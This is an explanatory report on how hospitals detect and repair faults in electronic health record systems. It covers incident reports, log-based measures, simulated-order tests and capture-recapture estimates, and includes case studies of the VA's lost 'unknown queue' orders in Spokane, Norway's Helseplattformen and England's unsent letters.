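Huddles aren't obviously better than incident reports at bringing out software problems. Such problems made up 7.5% of the concerns raised in huddles, compared with 0.5% of incident reports in Pennsylvania, where a keyword search was used to find them, and 14% at a Finnish hospital, where experts read every report. The advantage of huddles is speed, because staff mention a problem within a day, and people from IT and other departments are there to say at once whether they have seen it too.

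If 35 people attend, a huddle uses almost nine hours of staff time a day, or about 40 minutes for each concern raised. Some people may also hesitate to describe a serious mistake to 30 colleagues. One person took brief notes, nobody checked whether the concerns were valid, and no one from Epic attended. Menon and colleagues don't report how many of the 245 problems the hospital fixed, or how many were already in its incident system.

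### Searching patient records for signs of harm

A trigger tool starts from the patient's record, so it can find harm that nobody reported. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* (Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure. Nurses look through a record for items on a standard list, such as a pressure ulcer or a readmission within 30 days. Each item is only a clue, so the nurses judge whether medical care may have injured the patient, and a doctor reviews their findings.

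The university hospital in Linköping, Sweden, has reviewed 20 randomly chosen records a month for adverse events since 2009. Nurses spend at most 20 minutes on each record, or less than seven hours a month for one nurse. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) covers the first four years. The reviewers found 271 adverse events in 960 records and judged 71% of them preventable. Only 17 of the 271 (6.3%) were also in the hospital's incident reporting system.

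Linköping's staff filed 24,834 reports over the same four years, but most of these must have concerned other things, such as near misses and risks.

Twenty records a month are too few to give an early warning. In an average month, about four of the twenty patients would have had an adverse event, and chance alone would produce seven or more about once a year, so one bad month after a go-live would be weak evidence of a problem. Comparing hospitals is even harder. Eggenschwiler and colleagues pooled 54 studies and estimated 30 adverse events per 100 admissions, but results varied so widely that a new study could plausibly find anything from 5 to 165. Reviewers also disagree about what counts as an adverse event.

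Computers can do the first step much faster. In five of the studies that Musy and colleagues reviewed, mostly at children's hospitals, a program searched the day's laboratory results or drug levels every night. An analyst then checked each alert against the patient's record and talked to the staff involved. Across 11 studies of automated triggers, a median of 40% of alerts pointed to a real adverse event. For alerts based on naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, the share ranged from 20% to 91%, so a hospital would have to measure the accuracy of its own triggers.

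Even an accurate trigger shows only that something hurt the patient. The need for naloxone suggests too much opioid, but the cause could be a misleading default dose or a wrongly set pump. The Swedish handbook sorts harm into 26 categories, including medication and medical devices, but has none for record software. Reviewers could add one, but a patient's record rarely shows what the doctor saw on the screen.

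### Orders that doctors take back

Suppose a doctor orders a drug, notices that the wrong patient's record is open, cancels the order and enters it for the right patient. Hardly anyone would file an incident report, but the system's log contains the order, the cancellation and the reorder. Jason Adelman, a patient-safety researcher, developed a measure called retract-and-reorder that flags an order if the clinician cancels it within ten minutes and places it for a different patient within the next ten. In the measure's first test, Adelman's team checked 223 flagged events and confirmed that 170 (76%) were orders for the wrong patient.

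In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's interview *Do Electronic Health Records Cause Patient Mixups?*, Adelman contrasted the log measure with voluntary reporting. One study had found an average of nine voluntary reports of wrong-patient orders per hospital per year, while the log measure detected more than 5,000 such orders at one large medical centre in one year. The figures come from different hospitals, and the log measure includes some false alarms, but neither could explain a gap of more than 500-fold.

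Adelman's group has since extended the method to other errors (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026, *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*). If a doctor cancels an order and places it again for the same patient with a new dose, the first dose was probably wrong. In 2018, clinicians at the group's health system placed 21.4 million orders and cancelled 385,965 of them within 30 minutes, more than 1,000 a day. They then re-entered 11,537 of the cancelled orders for another patient and 112,114 for the same patient with some detail changed.

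A doctor might change an order for reasons other than correcting an error, such as replacing one 40 mg tablet with two of 20 mg or adjusting a dose after a new laboratory result. To identify the errors, the team runs a search every 30 minutes, and each new event produces an email with the details. A researcher phones the clinician within six hours and asks open questions, such as what happened and why. Two clinicians then decide independently whether the event was an error. In a preliminary test of the measure for wrong frequencies (a drug ordered once a day instead of twice, say), 130 of 151 events were errors.

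The calls also corrected a mistaken belief about why doctors order for the wrong patient. Earlier focus groups and surveys had suggested that doctors were clicking on the adjacent name in a list. Clinicians who were called soon after the error gave that reason in only 10.6% of cases and cited interruptions in 80.6%. A hospital that relied on the focus groups might have put more space between the names, which wouldn't prevent errors caused by interruptions.

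With so many events to count, researchers can also test remedies properly, which they couldn't do with nine incident reports per hospital per year. Safety experts had advised hospitals to let clinicians open only one patient's record at a time. Adelman's team randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians either to that limit or to a limit of four records. The two groups had similar error rates, 88 and 91 per 100,000 ordering sessions, but clinicians allowed four records usually had only one open, so the trial couldn't settle whether the stricter limit helps. In a children's hospital system, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues found 40% lower odds of a flagged event when the record displayed the patient's photograph (*Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, 2024).

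Retract-and-reorder can detect errors that nobody reports, but only if the clinician notices them quickly. It misses errors that reach the patient, and a software change could make its count misleading. Suppose doctors place 100 orders a month for the wrong patient and correct 80 of them in time. An upgrade then makes the patient's name harder to read, so wrong orders rise to 120 and doctors correct only 60 in time. Flagged events fall by a quarter, while uncorrected errors triple from 20 to 60.

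The research is also fairly narrow. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) found only 15 papers published up to 2021.

### Dangerous orders for invented patients

Incident reports and retracted orders will both miss many warnings that fail to appear. A hospital can test for these failures by deliberately entering dangerous orders. The Leapfrog Group, which rates American hospitals on safety, includes such a test in its yearly survey. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) explains how it works.

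Someone at the hospital downloads a set of invented patients, with diagnoses and laboratory results, and admits them in the live record system. A clinician familiar with the system then orders drugs for them and writes down every warning that appears. Almost all the dangerous orders come from real cases in which a patient was injured or died. The test also includes harmless orders, so a hospital can't score well by claiming a warning for every order. Most hospitals finish in two to three hours and receive their score immediately.

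Hospitals' average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. They did best on allergies, where their systems warned about 98.4% of dangerous orders in 2018. They did much worse (33.2%) when the danger depended on the patient's diagnosis. The software can detect that kind of danger only by comparing the drug with other parts of the record.

*Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (January 2026) shows that a hospital can't rely on the vendor's own testing. Co, Strasberg and colleagues switched on every warning in Medi-Span, a product that supplies the rules behind drug warnings, ran the test on it, and compared the result with the scores of hospitals that used the same product.

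| Type of dangerous order | Factory settings | Hospital average, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient is allergic to the drug | 100% | 96.6% |
| Single dose is too high | 100% | 80.6% |
| Drug interacts with another | 100% | 78.0% |
| Drug is unsafe with the diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Drug is unsafe at the patient's age | 100% | 22.0% |
| Drug is to be given by the wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |
| All types tested | 94% | 65.7% |

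Individual hospitals scored anywhere from 24.2% to 100%. On average they received a warning for only 81.2% of the orders that could have killed the patient. The brand of record system explained about 0.1% of the variation in scores, and hospitals that share both a record system and a drug-warning product still differ. In 2024, scores within one group of 16 such hospitals ranged from 26% to 89%. Co and colleagues attribute the differences to how each hospital sets up the product. (Two of the five authors work for the company that sells Medi-Span, so they have a reason to blame the hospitals, but they also published the product's poor result on routes.)

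The factory score isn't a realistic target, because doctors ignore warnings when there are too many, so hospitals switch some off. In the VA's diuretic overdose, staff overrode a dose warning that would have counted as a success in the Leapfrog test. Sometimes a hospital can remove the dangerous option instead of warning about it. Vincristine, a cancer drug, is deadly if injected into the spine, so some hospitals let prescribers order it only for injection into a vein.

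Higher scores seem to go with safer care. Co and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which hospitals had 43% fewer preventable drug injuries for each five-point increase in score. If that held across the range, a hospital scoring 20 points higher would have about 90% fewer injuries, which is more than warnings alone could plausibly achieve. Hospitals that set up their warnings carefully are probably careful in other ways too.

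A hospital meets the Leapfrog Group's standard if its system warns about 60% of common, serious prescribing errors and staff enter at least 85% of inpatient drug orders through it, according to the group's *Factsheet* (2026). The group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* reports that 90% of hospitals met the standard by 2025, up from 66% in 2018. A hospital can therefore pass while its system gives no warning for four in ten of the test's dangerous orders. The test is more useful for finding gaps to fix, and Classen and colleagues suggest running one at least every year or after upgrades. Co and colleagues want hospitals to test AI tools for ordering drugs in a similar way, because local data affect how these tools perform and their performance can drift. But any such test finds only the dangers its designers thought of.

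### Several channels in one place

*To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) compared record review with four reporting systems at 14 Dutch hospitals. Reviewers had read 5,375 patients' records from 2004 and found 498 adverse events in 441 patients. The researchers then searched for the same 5,375 patients in staff incident reports, informal complaints, formal complaints and legal claims, and found at least one report for 348 of them.

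Sixty-two patients had both an adverse event and a report, but in most cases the report was about something else. For example, a family might complain about how a doctor spoke to them when the reviewers had found a wrong dose. Only 16 patients had a report that described the adverse event or was related to it. These reports covered 18 of the 498 events (3.6%). Staff reported ten of the 18 and patients or relatives reported nine, including one event reported by both.

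Staff and patients also reported different sorts of events. Those that staff reported were more preventable, and those that patients reported tended to be more severe, although chance could explain the difference in severity. Of the 69 patient complaints and claims in the sample, 11 (16%) matched an adverse event, compared with 12 of the 353 staff incident reports (3%). A hospital that sends complaints to a customer-service office and never shows them to its safety team would miss the adverse events that patients reported.

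In the other large comparison, at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, Levtzion-Korach, Frankel and colleagues sorted reports from five sources into the same 23 categories and found little overlap (*Integrating incident data from five reporting systems to assess patient safety*, 2010). The counts below come from a blog post about the study, *Six blind men from Indostan* (2023). They cover 22 months, except for the malpractice claims, which cover ten years.

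| Source | Number | Typical problems |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 8,616 | Mislabelled specimens and other mix-ups, falls, medication errors |
| Patient complaints | 4,722 | Communication, support services, scheduling |
| Reports to risk management | 1,003 | Technical skill, clinical judgement, behaviour of patients and families |
| Malpractice claims | 322 | Clinical judgement, communication |
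| Executive walk rounds | 61 | Equipment, supplies, the electronic record |

On a walk round, senior managers visit a ward and talk to the staff. The electronic record was a leading topic across 61 of these visits but not across more than 8,000 incident reports. This is probably because staff use an incident form to describe what happened to a patient, while a visiting manager can ask them what gets in their way. Staff may never connect a slow or confusing screen with any particular incident.

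The mix of reporters also differs by channel. Doctors made half of the reports to risk management, the office that handles legal exposure, but only 2.5% of the incident reports. Nurses made most of those. Doctors place most of the orders, so a hospital that reads only its incident reports will hear little from the main users of the ordering software.

Both studies used data from around 2004 to 2006 and covered harm or complaints from all causes. They are good evidence that channels overlap very little, but they can't show which channel is best at finding software faults.

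### Estimating what every channel missed

When two channels find mostly different problems, both have probably missed many more. The capture-recapture method estimates the total number of problems from the overlap. Ecologists use it to count animals, and *Estimating the Total Number of Residential Fire-Related Incidents* applies it to house fires in Australia.

Suppose a hospital's help desk finds 60 problems, its incident reports find 40, and 12 are in both. The incident reports have picked up 12 of the 60 problems that the help desk knows about, or 20%. If they pick up the same share of all problems, then their 40 must be 20% of the total:

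$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{60 \times 40}{12} = 200$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of problems each channel found, and $m$ is the number both found. Together the two channels have found 88 different problems, so about 112 remain. The method also gives each channel's capture rate without an audit, 30% for the help desk and 20% for incident reports.

With so few matches, the estimate is rough. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses a version by Chapman that reduces the bias in small samples:

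$$N = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1 = \frac{61 \times 41}{13} - 1 \approx 191$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 118 to 265, and even that assumes that the method's conditions hold. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, which used capture-recapture on two French databases, lists six:

- Every case is real, and both channels define a case in the same way.
- Every case has the same chance of being found.
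- No cases enter or leave the population during the count.
- Both channels cover the same place and period.
- Someone has correctly identified all the cases that appear in both.
- The channels are independent, so a case that one has found is neither more nor less likely to turn up in the other.

Software faults easily break the second and sixth conditions. For example, a hospital might have 100 crashes and 100 patient mix-ups. The help desk hears of 60 crashes and five mix-ups, while incident reports cover five crashes and 40 mix-ups. If the channels are independent within each type, three crashes and two mix-ups will appear in both. The formula then gives 65 × 45 / 5 = 585 problems, nearly three times the true 200. Estimating each type separately gives the correct 100 crashes and 100 mix-ups, but a real hospital would have very few matches in each group. The estimate can also be too low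 if staff report alarming problems through both channels and don't report minor ones, because the overlap is then large.

The Dutch figures fail more obviously. Record review found 441 patients with an adverse event, the reporting systems had 348 patients with a report, and 16 were in both:

$$N = \frac{441 \times 348}{16} \approx 9{,}592$$

The reviewers read only 5,375 records, so they can't have covered 9,592 harmed patients, or the 9,073 that Chapman's version gives. Both estimates fail because the first condition wasn't met. Reviewers counted injuries, while the reports covered anything that staff or patients wanted to raise, including rudeness and near misses, so most of the 348 reported patients could never have matched.

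Counting only the reports that described an adverse event doesn't fix the estimate. The researchers identified those reports by matching them to the reviewers' findings, so all 16 patients would be in both groups and the formula would give 441 × 16 / 16 = 441. That would mean the reviewers had missed nothing, which the study didn't test. To get a usable estimate, someone would have to judge every report by the reviewers' definition of an adverse event before looking for matches.

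A hospital could do this for software by giving each distinct fault a number and recording which channels found it. It should count faults rather than events, because a ticket and an incident report about the same bad screen may involve different patients.

### How the channels compare

In the table, speed is the time from an event until someone who could act on it might learn of it, and capture is the channel's capture rate. The entries for cost and strength of evidence are judgements based on the studies described so far.

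| Channel | Speed | Capture | Kinds of problem found | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Days to weeks | About 1% to 6% in most audits | Events that staff recognise, often with a useful description | Low to collect, moderate to read | Strong on low capture |
| Tickets | Same day | Unknown | Crashes, access problems, anything that stops work | Low to collect, moderate to read in full | Weak, mainly one inspection at Spokane |
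| Floor support | Minutes to hours | Unknown | Confusing screens, gaps in training | Very high | Weak, because nobody counted hazards |
| Huddles | One day | Unknown | Faults that staff will raise in front of colleagues | Nine staff hours a day in the example above | Weak, one hospital |
| Observation | Immediate for the observer, months for a full study | High for visible actions | Workarounds, errors that nobody noticed | High | Moderate, good studies at few sites |
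| Log measures | Under an hour if automated | High for quickly corrected slips, none for unnoticed ones | Orders for the wrong patient, dose or frequency | Moderate to set up, then low | Strong for wrong-patient orders |
| Record review | Weeks to months, or overnight with automated triggers | Highest for injuries | Harm of every cause, seldom the software's part in it | Moderate | Strong for harm, weak for software faults |
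| Simulated orders | Same day | High for the dangers tested, none for others | Missing warnings | Two to three hours per test | Strong for warnings, moderate for harm |
| Outcome figures | Weeks for a catastrophe, years for a small rise | Only large effects | Deaths, readmissions, delays | Low | Strong for the average hospital, weak for any one |

Of these channels, only incident reports have been repeatedly checked against a more complete count, from record review or observers, at the same hospitals. Koppel's barcode study compared observation with override logs, but the hospitals only partly overlapped.

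No head-to-head study seems to exist for tickets, floor support or huddles. Nobody knows whether a huddle would have revealed the faults buried in Spokane's tickets, or whether Vanderbilt's helpers noticed hazards that its incident system missed. For log measures, the contrast between nine reports and 5,000 flagged orders comes from separate studies. No one has published a comparison of all these channels during a single go-live, when new faults are most common.

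## Why did failures that staff had found stay unrepaired?

On 28 October 2020, four days after the VA's hospital in Spokane began using its new record system, a radiology technician filed a ticket about missing orders. Patients had been asking about appointments that nobody had scheduled. The next day, service desk staff at Cerner, the system's vendor, found more than 2,000 lost orders. The hospital and Cerner both had evidence of the fault within a week of the launch, but the system was still misdirecting orders 20 months later. VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022) describes what happened in between.

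### Where the orders went

When a doctor in Spokane ordered a follow-up appointment or an X-ray, the screen showed a drop-down list of places to send the order. Each type of order worked only with the locations that Cerner had matched to it in the software, but the list showed every location at the hospital. If the doctor picked an unmatched one, the system accepted the signature, showed the order as successfully placed and sent it to a holding list called the unknown queue. The clinic that should have acted on the order never received it. Hospital staff couldn't see the queue, and most didn't know it existed.

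The VA's old record system warned doctors when an order was invalid and would not let them sign it, so they could correct it immediately. A leader at the Veterans Health Administration compared the new system to a post office stuffing "undeliverable mail behind a bush".

From go-live to June 2021, the system sent 11,043 orders to the queue. Of these, 8,531 were radiology orders, including the first 2,000, which staff had retyped from the old system during the changeover. The other 2,512, about ten a day, included appointments, heart tracings and referrals. One patient had 29 orders in the queue.

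Fixing an order required work from two organisations. A Cerner employee sent the hospital a daily list, and hospital staff then cancelled each order and re-entered it with a matched location.

| Date | Event | Time since the first ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2020 | Radiology technician files the first ticket | |
| May 2021 | VHA safety team arrives in Spokane | About 7 months |
| June 2021 | Clinical review of the lost orders begins | About 8 months |
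| September 2021 | Cerner removes unmatched locations from the list | About 11 months |
| February 2022 | Cerner adds an alert for doctors who pick an unmatched location | About 15 months |
| 11 March 2022 | VHA can list the queue's contents without Cerner's help | 16 months |
| 16 May 2022 | Inspectors find 206 orders in the queue | 18 months |
| 23 June 2022 | Inspectors find 522 orders in the queue | 20 months |

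### Patients harmed after the first ticket

The safety team listed 60 concerns about the new system. It scored faults by how badly they could hurt someone and how often they might happen, and VHA added a score for how hard they were to detect. The unknown queue was rated major, frequent and very difficult to detect, a combination that required immediate action to prevent harm.

Clinicians then made 1,286 assessments of what had happened to patients whose orders went missing. They classed 149 cases, about one in nine, as adverse events: two major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. VHA's "minor" category means no injury, no extended stay and no increase in the level of care, so many of those 95 would count as near misses under the definition used here.

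Even so, the "minor" category can hide serious delays. In March 2021 a doctor ordered treatment for a patient with uncontrolled diabetes, and the order went to the queue. The patient got the appointment 14 months later, after a second order. By then a doctor had also diagnosed kidney disease due to diabetes, though the delay may not have caused it.

An order for compression stockings for a patient with swollen legs went to the queue in early December 2020, more than a month after the technician's ticket. The following May, the patient needed urgent care for worse swelling. In one of the two major cases, a psychiatrist wanted a follow-up appointment in four weeks with a homeless veteran at risk of suicide, but nobody booked it. Two weeks after the appointment should have happened, the veteran called a crisis line with a plan for self-harm and went into hospital.

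VHA's counts of harm are hard to reconcile. A briefing paper for a congressional hearing in November 2021 listed two major, 21 moderate and 185 mild harms from all the new system's faults, with more than 2,000 reports still to review. A later analysis, up to May 2022, covered only 1,134 reports, presumably because it defined a report more narrowly. It found one catastrophic harm (death or a major permanent loss of function) and two major ones. The inspectors didn't check VHA's data independently.

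### What the VA's leaders disputed

Deputy Secretary Donald Remy accepted both of the inspectors' recommendations but objected to much of the report. He conceded only that the backlog had "potentially resulted in harm". The inspectors pointed out that VHA's own clinicians had found the harm. Remy had received a description of the suicidal veteran's case in November 2021, and his testimony to Congress that month didn't mention harm to patients. The director of the rollout programme received details in December, but told Congress in April 2022 that there wasn't "any evidence that it has harmed any patients".

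Remy also wrote that orders go unfilled mainly because of human error, such as typing mistakes. The inspectors answered that doctors had chosen from a list the software offered, and that the software had then confirmed the order. The inspectors' answer is better, because the old system caught such errors before they could affect anyone.

Remy's objection to the count was stronger. He argued that the radiology orders weren't really unfilled, because they were for patients who walked in without an appointment. The inspectors kept them in the count because radiology staff had to deal with every one. Remy accepted that the other 2,512 orders had gone unfilled, which he blamed on a six-week period when staff didn't manage the queue and Cerner didn't remind them to.

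The two sides also disagreed about whether Cerner had warned the VA. Customers had discussed trouble with the queue on a Cerner help forum since 2014, and a Cerner leader told the inspectors that every client has one. After the inspectors circulated their draft, the company produced documentation that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020. That leader and the leader's supervisor said they hadn't known about it before go-live, and the VA's programme office couldn't supply the email that supposedly recorded the approval. Remy added that VHA staff had attended a workshop in 2020 where the queue came up. Even if that is right, the workshop didn't tell anyone in Spokane to check the queue every morning. The notice that Remy cited as informing users went out on 23 September 2021, 11 months after go-live.

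The last dispute was over whether the problem still existed. In June 2022 the programme's director told the inspectors that the work was complete and the queue held 28 orders on average. That same morning the inspectors had run the report themselves and counted 522. Both figures could be correct. According to Remy's memo, the average of 28 was for Spokane alone, and Spokane had only five orders in its queue that day. Nearly all of the 522 must therefore have been at the other five sites. Spokane, which had averaged 1,221 in December 2020, had learned to empty its queue, but the newer sites apparently hadn't. (The count doesn't show how long the orders had been waiting. If most were from that morning, it would be much less worrying.)

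Hospital leaders in the region told VHA that they wanted to keep the queue because it at least showed them which orders had failed. The inspectors said that keeping or abolishing it was a false choice. A hospital can keep a list of failed orders and still insist that the software stop showing them to doctors as successful.

### Why the repair took so long

People usually press for a repair when a fault gets in their way, but this one rarely did. The doctor saw a confirmation, the clinic wasn't expecting the order, and the patient might assume that appointments took a while. Staff could learn of a particular lost order only if the patient asked about it, and patients had no help desk to call.

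Once people knew about the queue, several organisations shared the work of dealing with it. Cerner was responsible for matching orders to locations, a separate VA office ran the rollout, VHA assessed the harm, and the hospital's staff retyped the orders. A senior leader in Spokane argued that Cerner should monitor the queue, because the design was "a set up for clinician failure". Cerner planned to keep reminding future sites to manage the queue. In May 2022 a VHA leader complained that Cerner seemed to expect the VA to "prove every single hole is truly a hole".

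Retyping the orders also made the fault tolerable, but the clinical review and the follow-up of lost orders took more than 1,000 hours of staff time, and monitoring the queue took another 165 hours over the next six months. The burden of the slow repair fell on the hospital, which couldn't change the software. Remy's response describes one sensible improvement, in which each new site would name one person to check the queue daily and two backups.

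Leaders who doubted that anyone had been harmed had less reason to hurry, though it is hard to say how much this mattered. Cerner removed the unmatched locations two months before Remy received the details of the harm, so his later objections can't explain the delay in removing them. His objections are more relevant to what happened at the next sites.

Other faults also went unrepaired for months. In *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case*, Case (2022) told Congress that inspectors had identified 37 issues in Spokane that were still unresolved after June 2021. By March 2022 the VA had resolved eight of them.

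### Norway's warnings

Norway's Helseplattformen runs on software from Epic, not Cerner, so it offers some evidence on whether the trouble in Spokane was specific to Cerner. Trondheim's care services started using the system in May 2022, six months before St. Olavs hospital. They reported faults in electronic messages, but according to Konsek, the company running the platform acted only after the hospital had also gone live. Some patients received care late, although the auditors found no serious harm.

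Riksrevisjonen, Norway's auditor general, concluded in October 2024 that serious faults were known before St. Olavs went live, but that nobody had raised and dealt with them. It used its most severe grade of criticism, which it seldom does, according to *Innføringen av Helseplattformen har truet pasientsikkerheten* (Riksrevisjonen og Trondheim kommunerevisjon, 2024), a summary of the findings.

Here too, it was unclear who had to act. The regional health authority and several municipalities jointly own the company that runs the platform. Stortinget, the Norwegian parliament, cites an external evaluation that found a complex structure with unclear decision-making authority and diffuse responsibility. Three years after the hospital's go-live, Norway's data protection authority was still finding weaknesses in how responsibilities were divided. It said that much had worked well enough only because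 the platform's users, especially the hospital trusts, had taken on responsibility that wasn't legally theirs, according to *Helseplattformen har gjort helsepersonell mindre effektive* (2025).

Norway's leaders reacted differently from the VA's. The regional health authority commissioned its own external review in 2023 and accepted much of the auditor general's criticism in 2024, as Digi.no's *Helse Midt-Norge tar selvkritikk for innføringen og styringen av Helseplattformen* reports. So known faults can go unrepaired even where leaders don't deny them, and unclear authority may be enough to cause this.

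Admitting the problems didn't solve them quickly either. In an April 2024 survey, 84% of doctors and 64% of nurses at St. Olavs said the system made patient safety worse, according to Digi.no's *Helseplattformen får totalslakt*. These are opinions, and staff also thought the system worked better than in 2023.

### Unsent letters in England

Newcastle's hospitals in England had a failure much like the unknown queue. BBC News reported in September 2023 that they had failed to send 24,000 letters to patients and their family doctors. Letters that needed approval from more than one senior doctor had gone into a folder that few staff knew existed, and some dated back to 2018. The doctor who dictated a letter had no reason to think it hadn't been sent, and the family doctor wasn't expecting it. Staff told the national care inspectorate about the problem during a routine visit.

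The BBC then sent freedom-of-information requests to hospital trusts across England. In May 2024 it reported that 21 trusts had more than 200,000 unsent letters between them. Trusts also linked IT problems to three deaths and 126 cases of serious harm. Each trust judged for itself what counted as a link, and trusts that keep better records would report more cases, so these figures are rough at best. But the letters show that in more than one health system, orders and messages can disappear without an error message.

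The English cases are weaker evidence about why repairs are slow. In Newcastle, the main failure was that nobody in charge noticed the folder for years. Nine days into the Spokane hospital's rollout, its ticket was four days old, and the long delay came afterwards.

### What outsiders added

The VA's inspectors had an advantage over hospital staff because they could question Cerner and the VA's leaders and check the answers against the system itself, as they did on the morning they counted 522 orders. Complaints to the inspectors' hotline also led to three of their reports on Spokane. Inspectors sometimes found faults that one hospital could hardly have seen. Fierce Healthcare's *Lawmakers grill VA, Oracle leaders over pharmacy-related patient safety issues* describes a coding error in the new system that sent out incorrect identifier numbers from the sites that used it. *More pharmacy problems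 endanger future of VA’s health records system* (Shane, 2024) reports a warning that nearly 250,000 patients' medication records might contain mistakes.

But inspectors can't order a repair. By July 2022 they had made 68 recommendations about the new system, and Case testified that 24 had been open for more than a year and six for more than two. The VA stopped further rollouts in April 2023, two and a half years after the technician's ticket. According to Healthcare Dive, the VA also renegotiated the contract so that the vendor would owe larger credits for missing targets on outages, usability and data exchange.

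Riksrevisjonen was slow too. It announced its inquiry in April 2023, five months after St. Olavs went live, according to Kommunal Rapport's *Riksrevisjonen skal granske Helseplattformen* (2023), and published the results 18 months later. Helse Møre og Romsdal, a neighbouring hospital trust that was next in line for the system, acted sooner. After looking at what had happened at St. Olavs, it judged that the system, as it stood in late November 2023, would very likely pose a serious threat to patient safety, and it proposed a two-year delay. Oslo Economics' *Innføring av Helseplattformen i Helse Møre og Romsdal HF* (2024) quotes the assessment. Seattle's children's hospital had also learned from Pittsburgh before any death rates were published. A hospital that is about to buy the same system has an obvious reason to ask hard questions and can still decide against buying it.

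Unions can criticise managers publicly without exposing the nurse or doctor who noticed a fault. After the auditor general's report, union representatives at St. Olavs asked the health minister to replace the regional authority's board, according to Digi.no's *Tillitsvalgte ved St. Olavs ber Vestre kaste styret i Helse Midt-Norge*. Such demands put pressure on leaders, but replacing the board doesn't by itself fix faults such as undelivered messages.

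Coroners and courts begin with the case of a single patient. In England, a coroner who believes that something could cause further deaths must write to whoever could prevent them, and the recipient has 56 days to reply. A coroner wrote one of these letters after a 31-year-old woman died from a blood clot in the lung at a hospital in Durham in December 2022. The hospital had recently introduced a new record system, and the coroner was concerned that it didn't clearly show emergency staff which patients were most seriously ill. These letters can describe a fault in detail, but they arrive after a death, and the recipient can reply without changing anything.

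In the United States, a veteran named Charles Bourg and his wife are suing the government and Oracle, which bought Cerner in 2022. They allege that faults in the record system delayed his cancer diagnosis by months and that the disease became terminal in the meantime, according to Healthcare Dive.

The BBC asked every hospital the same question. No single trust could have known that 20 others also had unsent letters. Of these outsiders, only the neighbouring trust could act before its own patients were at risk.

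### Contracts that limit what users may say

For years, many American vendors' contracts treated screenshots and descriptions of faults as confidential, which made it harder for hospitals to warn each other. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended that vendors stop preventing customers from sharing safety information. In 2015 Politico obtained contracts through public-records requests and found such "gag clauses" in agreements with several of the largest vendors.

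Vendors had a reasonable interest in protecting their designs from competitors, but a hospital usually has to show others a misleading drop-down list to warn them about it. The contracts could also leave the hospital liable for any resulting harm. Ross Koppel, who led the barcode study, and David Kreda argued in 2009 that "hold harmless" clauses shifted responsibility for faulty software to its users, even when those users had followed the vendor's instructions.

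A 2020 federal rule, based on a 2016 law, barred developers of certified record software from restricting what users say about its usability, its security or their experience with it. The rule gave the strongest protection to reports about hazards and harm, though developers could still protect some trade secrets. It applied to companies in the government's certification programme for health software, so it might not cover a firm that sells only an uncertified AI tool. A deployer would then have to negotiate the right to share information about faults before signing a contract.

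Cerner's customers had written about the unknown queue on the company's own forum for years, but this didn't help the VA because nobody passed the information to the people in Spokane who needed it. There is no evidence that a gag clause hid the queue.

### The VA's second attempt

The VA resumed its rollout in 2026, after a three-year pause to make improvements. *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, 18 November 2026 testimony from Congress's auditor, GAO, reports that 13 medical centres went live in six months. The first six centres had taken from October 2020 to March 2024. The VA plans to bring 26 more live in 2027.

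VA officials told GAO that the four Michigan centres in this year's rollout were generally meeting their performance targets, which the officials took to mean that the sites could serve veterans about as well as before. EconoTimes' *VA Plans 26 EHR Deployments in 2027 as GAO Flags Scheduling Gaps* (2026) reports that a user survey was not yet complete and that GAO had not assessed whether the measures were valid or the data reliable. The VA had also not fully carried out 11 of GAO's 18 earlier recommendations. Still, having figures at all is progress, because when inspectors visited Spokane, so many measures were missing that managers sometimes had to give their "best estimates".

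In *Beyond Go-Live*, the VFW, a large veterans' organisation, credits preparation and direct contact with veterans for progress in four states, though it also wants Congress to keep watching. VA Secretary Doug Collins attributes progress to the decision to standardise about 90% of the product across hospitals, according to *Here's how Congress, stakeholders are preparing for Oracle execs to testify* (Will, 2026). Standardising should make repairs easier, because one correction can serve every site. It may not prevent another unknown queue, because someone must still match orders to each hospital's own clinics locally.

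Critics think the VA is moving too fast. In December 2025 a group of senators wrote that it hadn't adequately addressed known defects and that staff struggled to reach the helpline, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Murray (2025). A VA spokesperson replied that the system had been "incident-free" 96.7% of the time over 18 months, against a target of 95%, and that staff satisfaction had doubled since 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Senators raise concerns over VA Oracle Health EHR rollout*. If "incident" means an outage or a slowdown, as seems likely, the 96.7% figure doesn't answer the senators' point about defects, because a system can lose orders unnoticed while running without interruption.

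At a hearing on the plan to switch on the record system at several sites at once, a congressman worried that staff might overlook problems, and a GAO director said it would be risky to deal with faults at several sites together. Oracle said it was confident it could manage, according to Healthcare Dive. In November 2026, an association of VA physicians and dentists asked for a pause, with independent safety reviews and repairs at the existing sites first (Graham, 2026, *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause*).

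A former Oracle employee makes the more serious allegation that the company laid her off for warning supervisors that poor training and unresolved clinical problems could endanger veterans (Oliverio, 2026, *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims*). This is one person's account, and Oracle was also cutting jobs more widely in 2026 (Washington Examiner, *Oracle layoffs raise new concerns for VA’s electronic medical records rollout*), so the warning may not have been the reason. If she is right, other employees who know of faults now have a reason to keep quiet.

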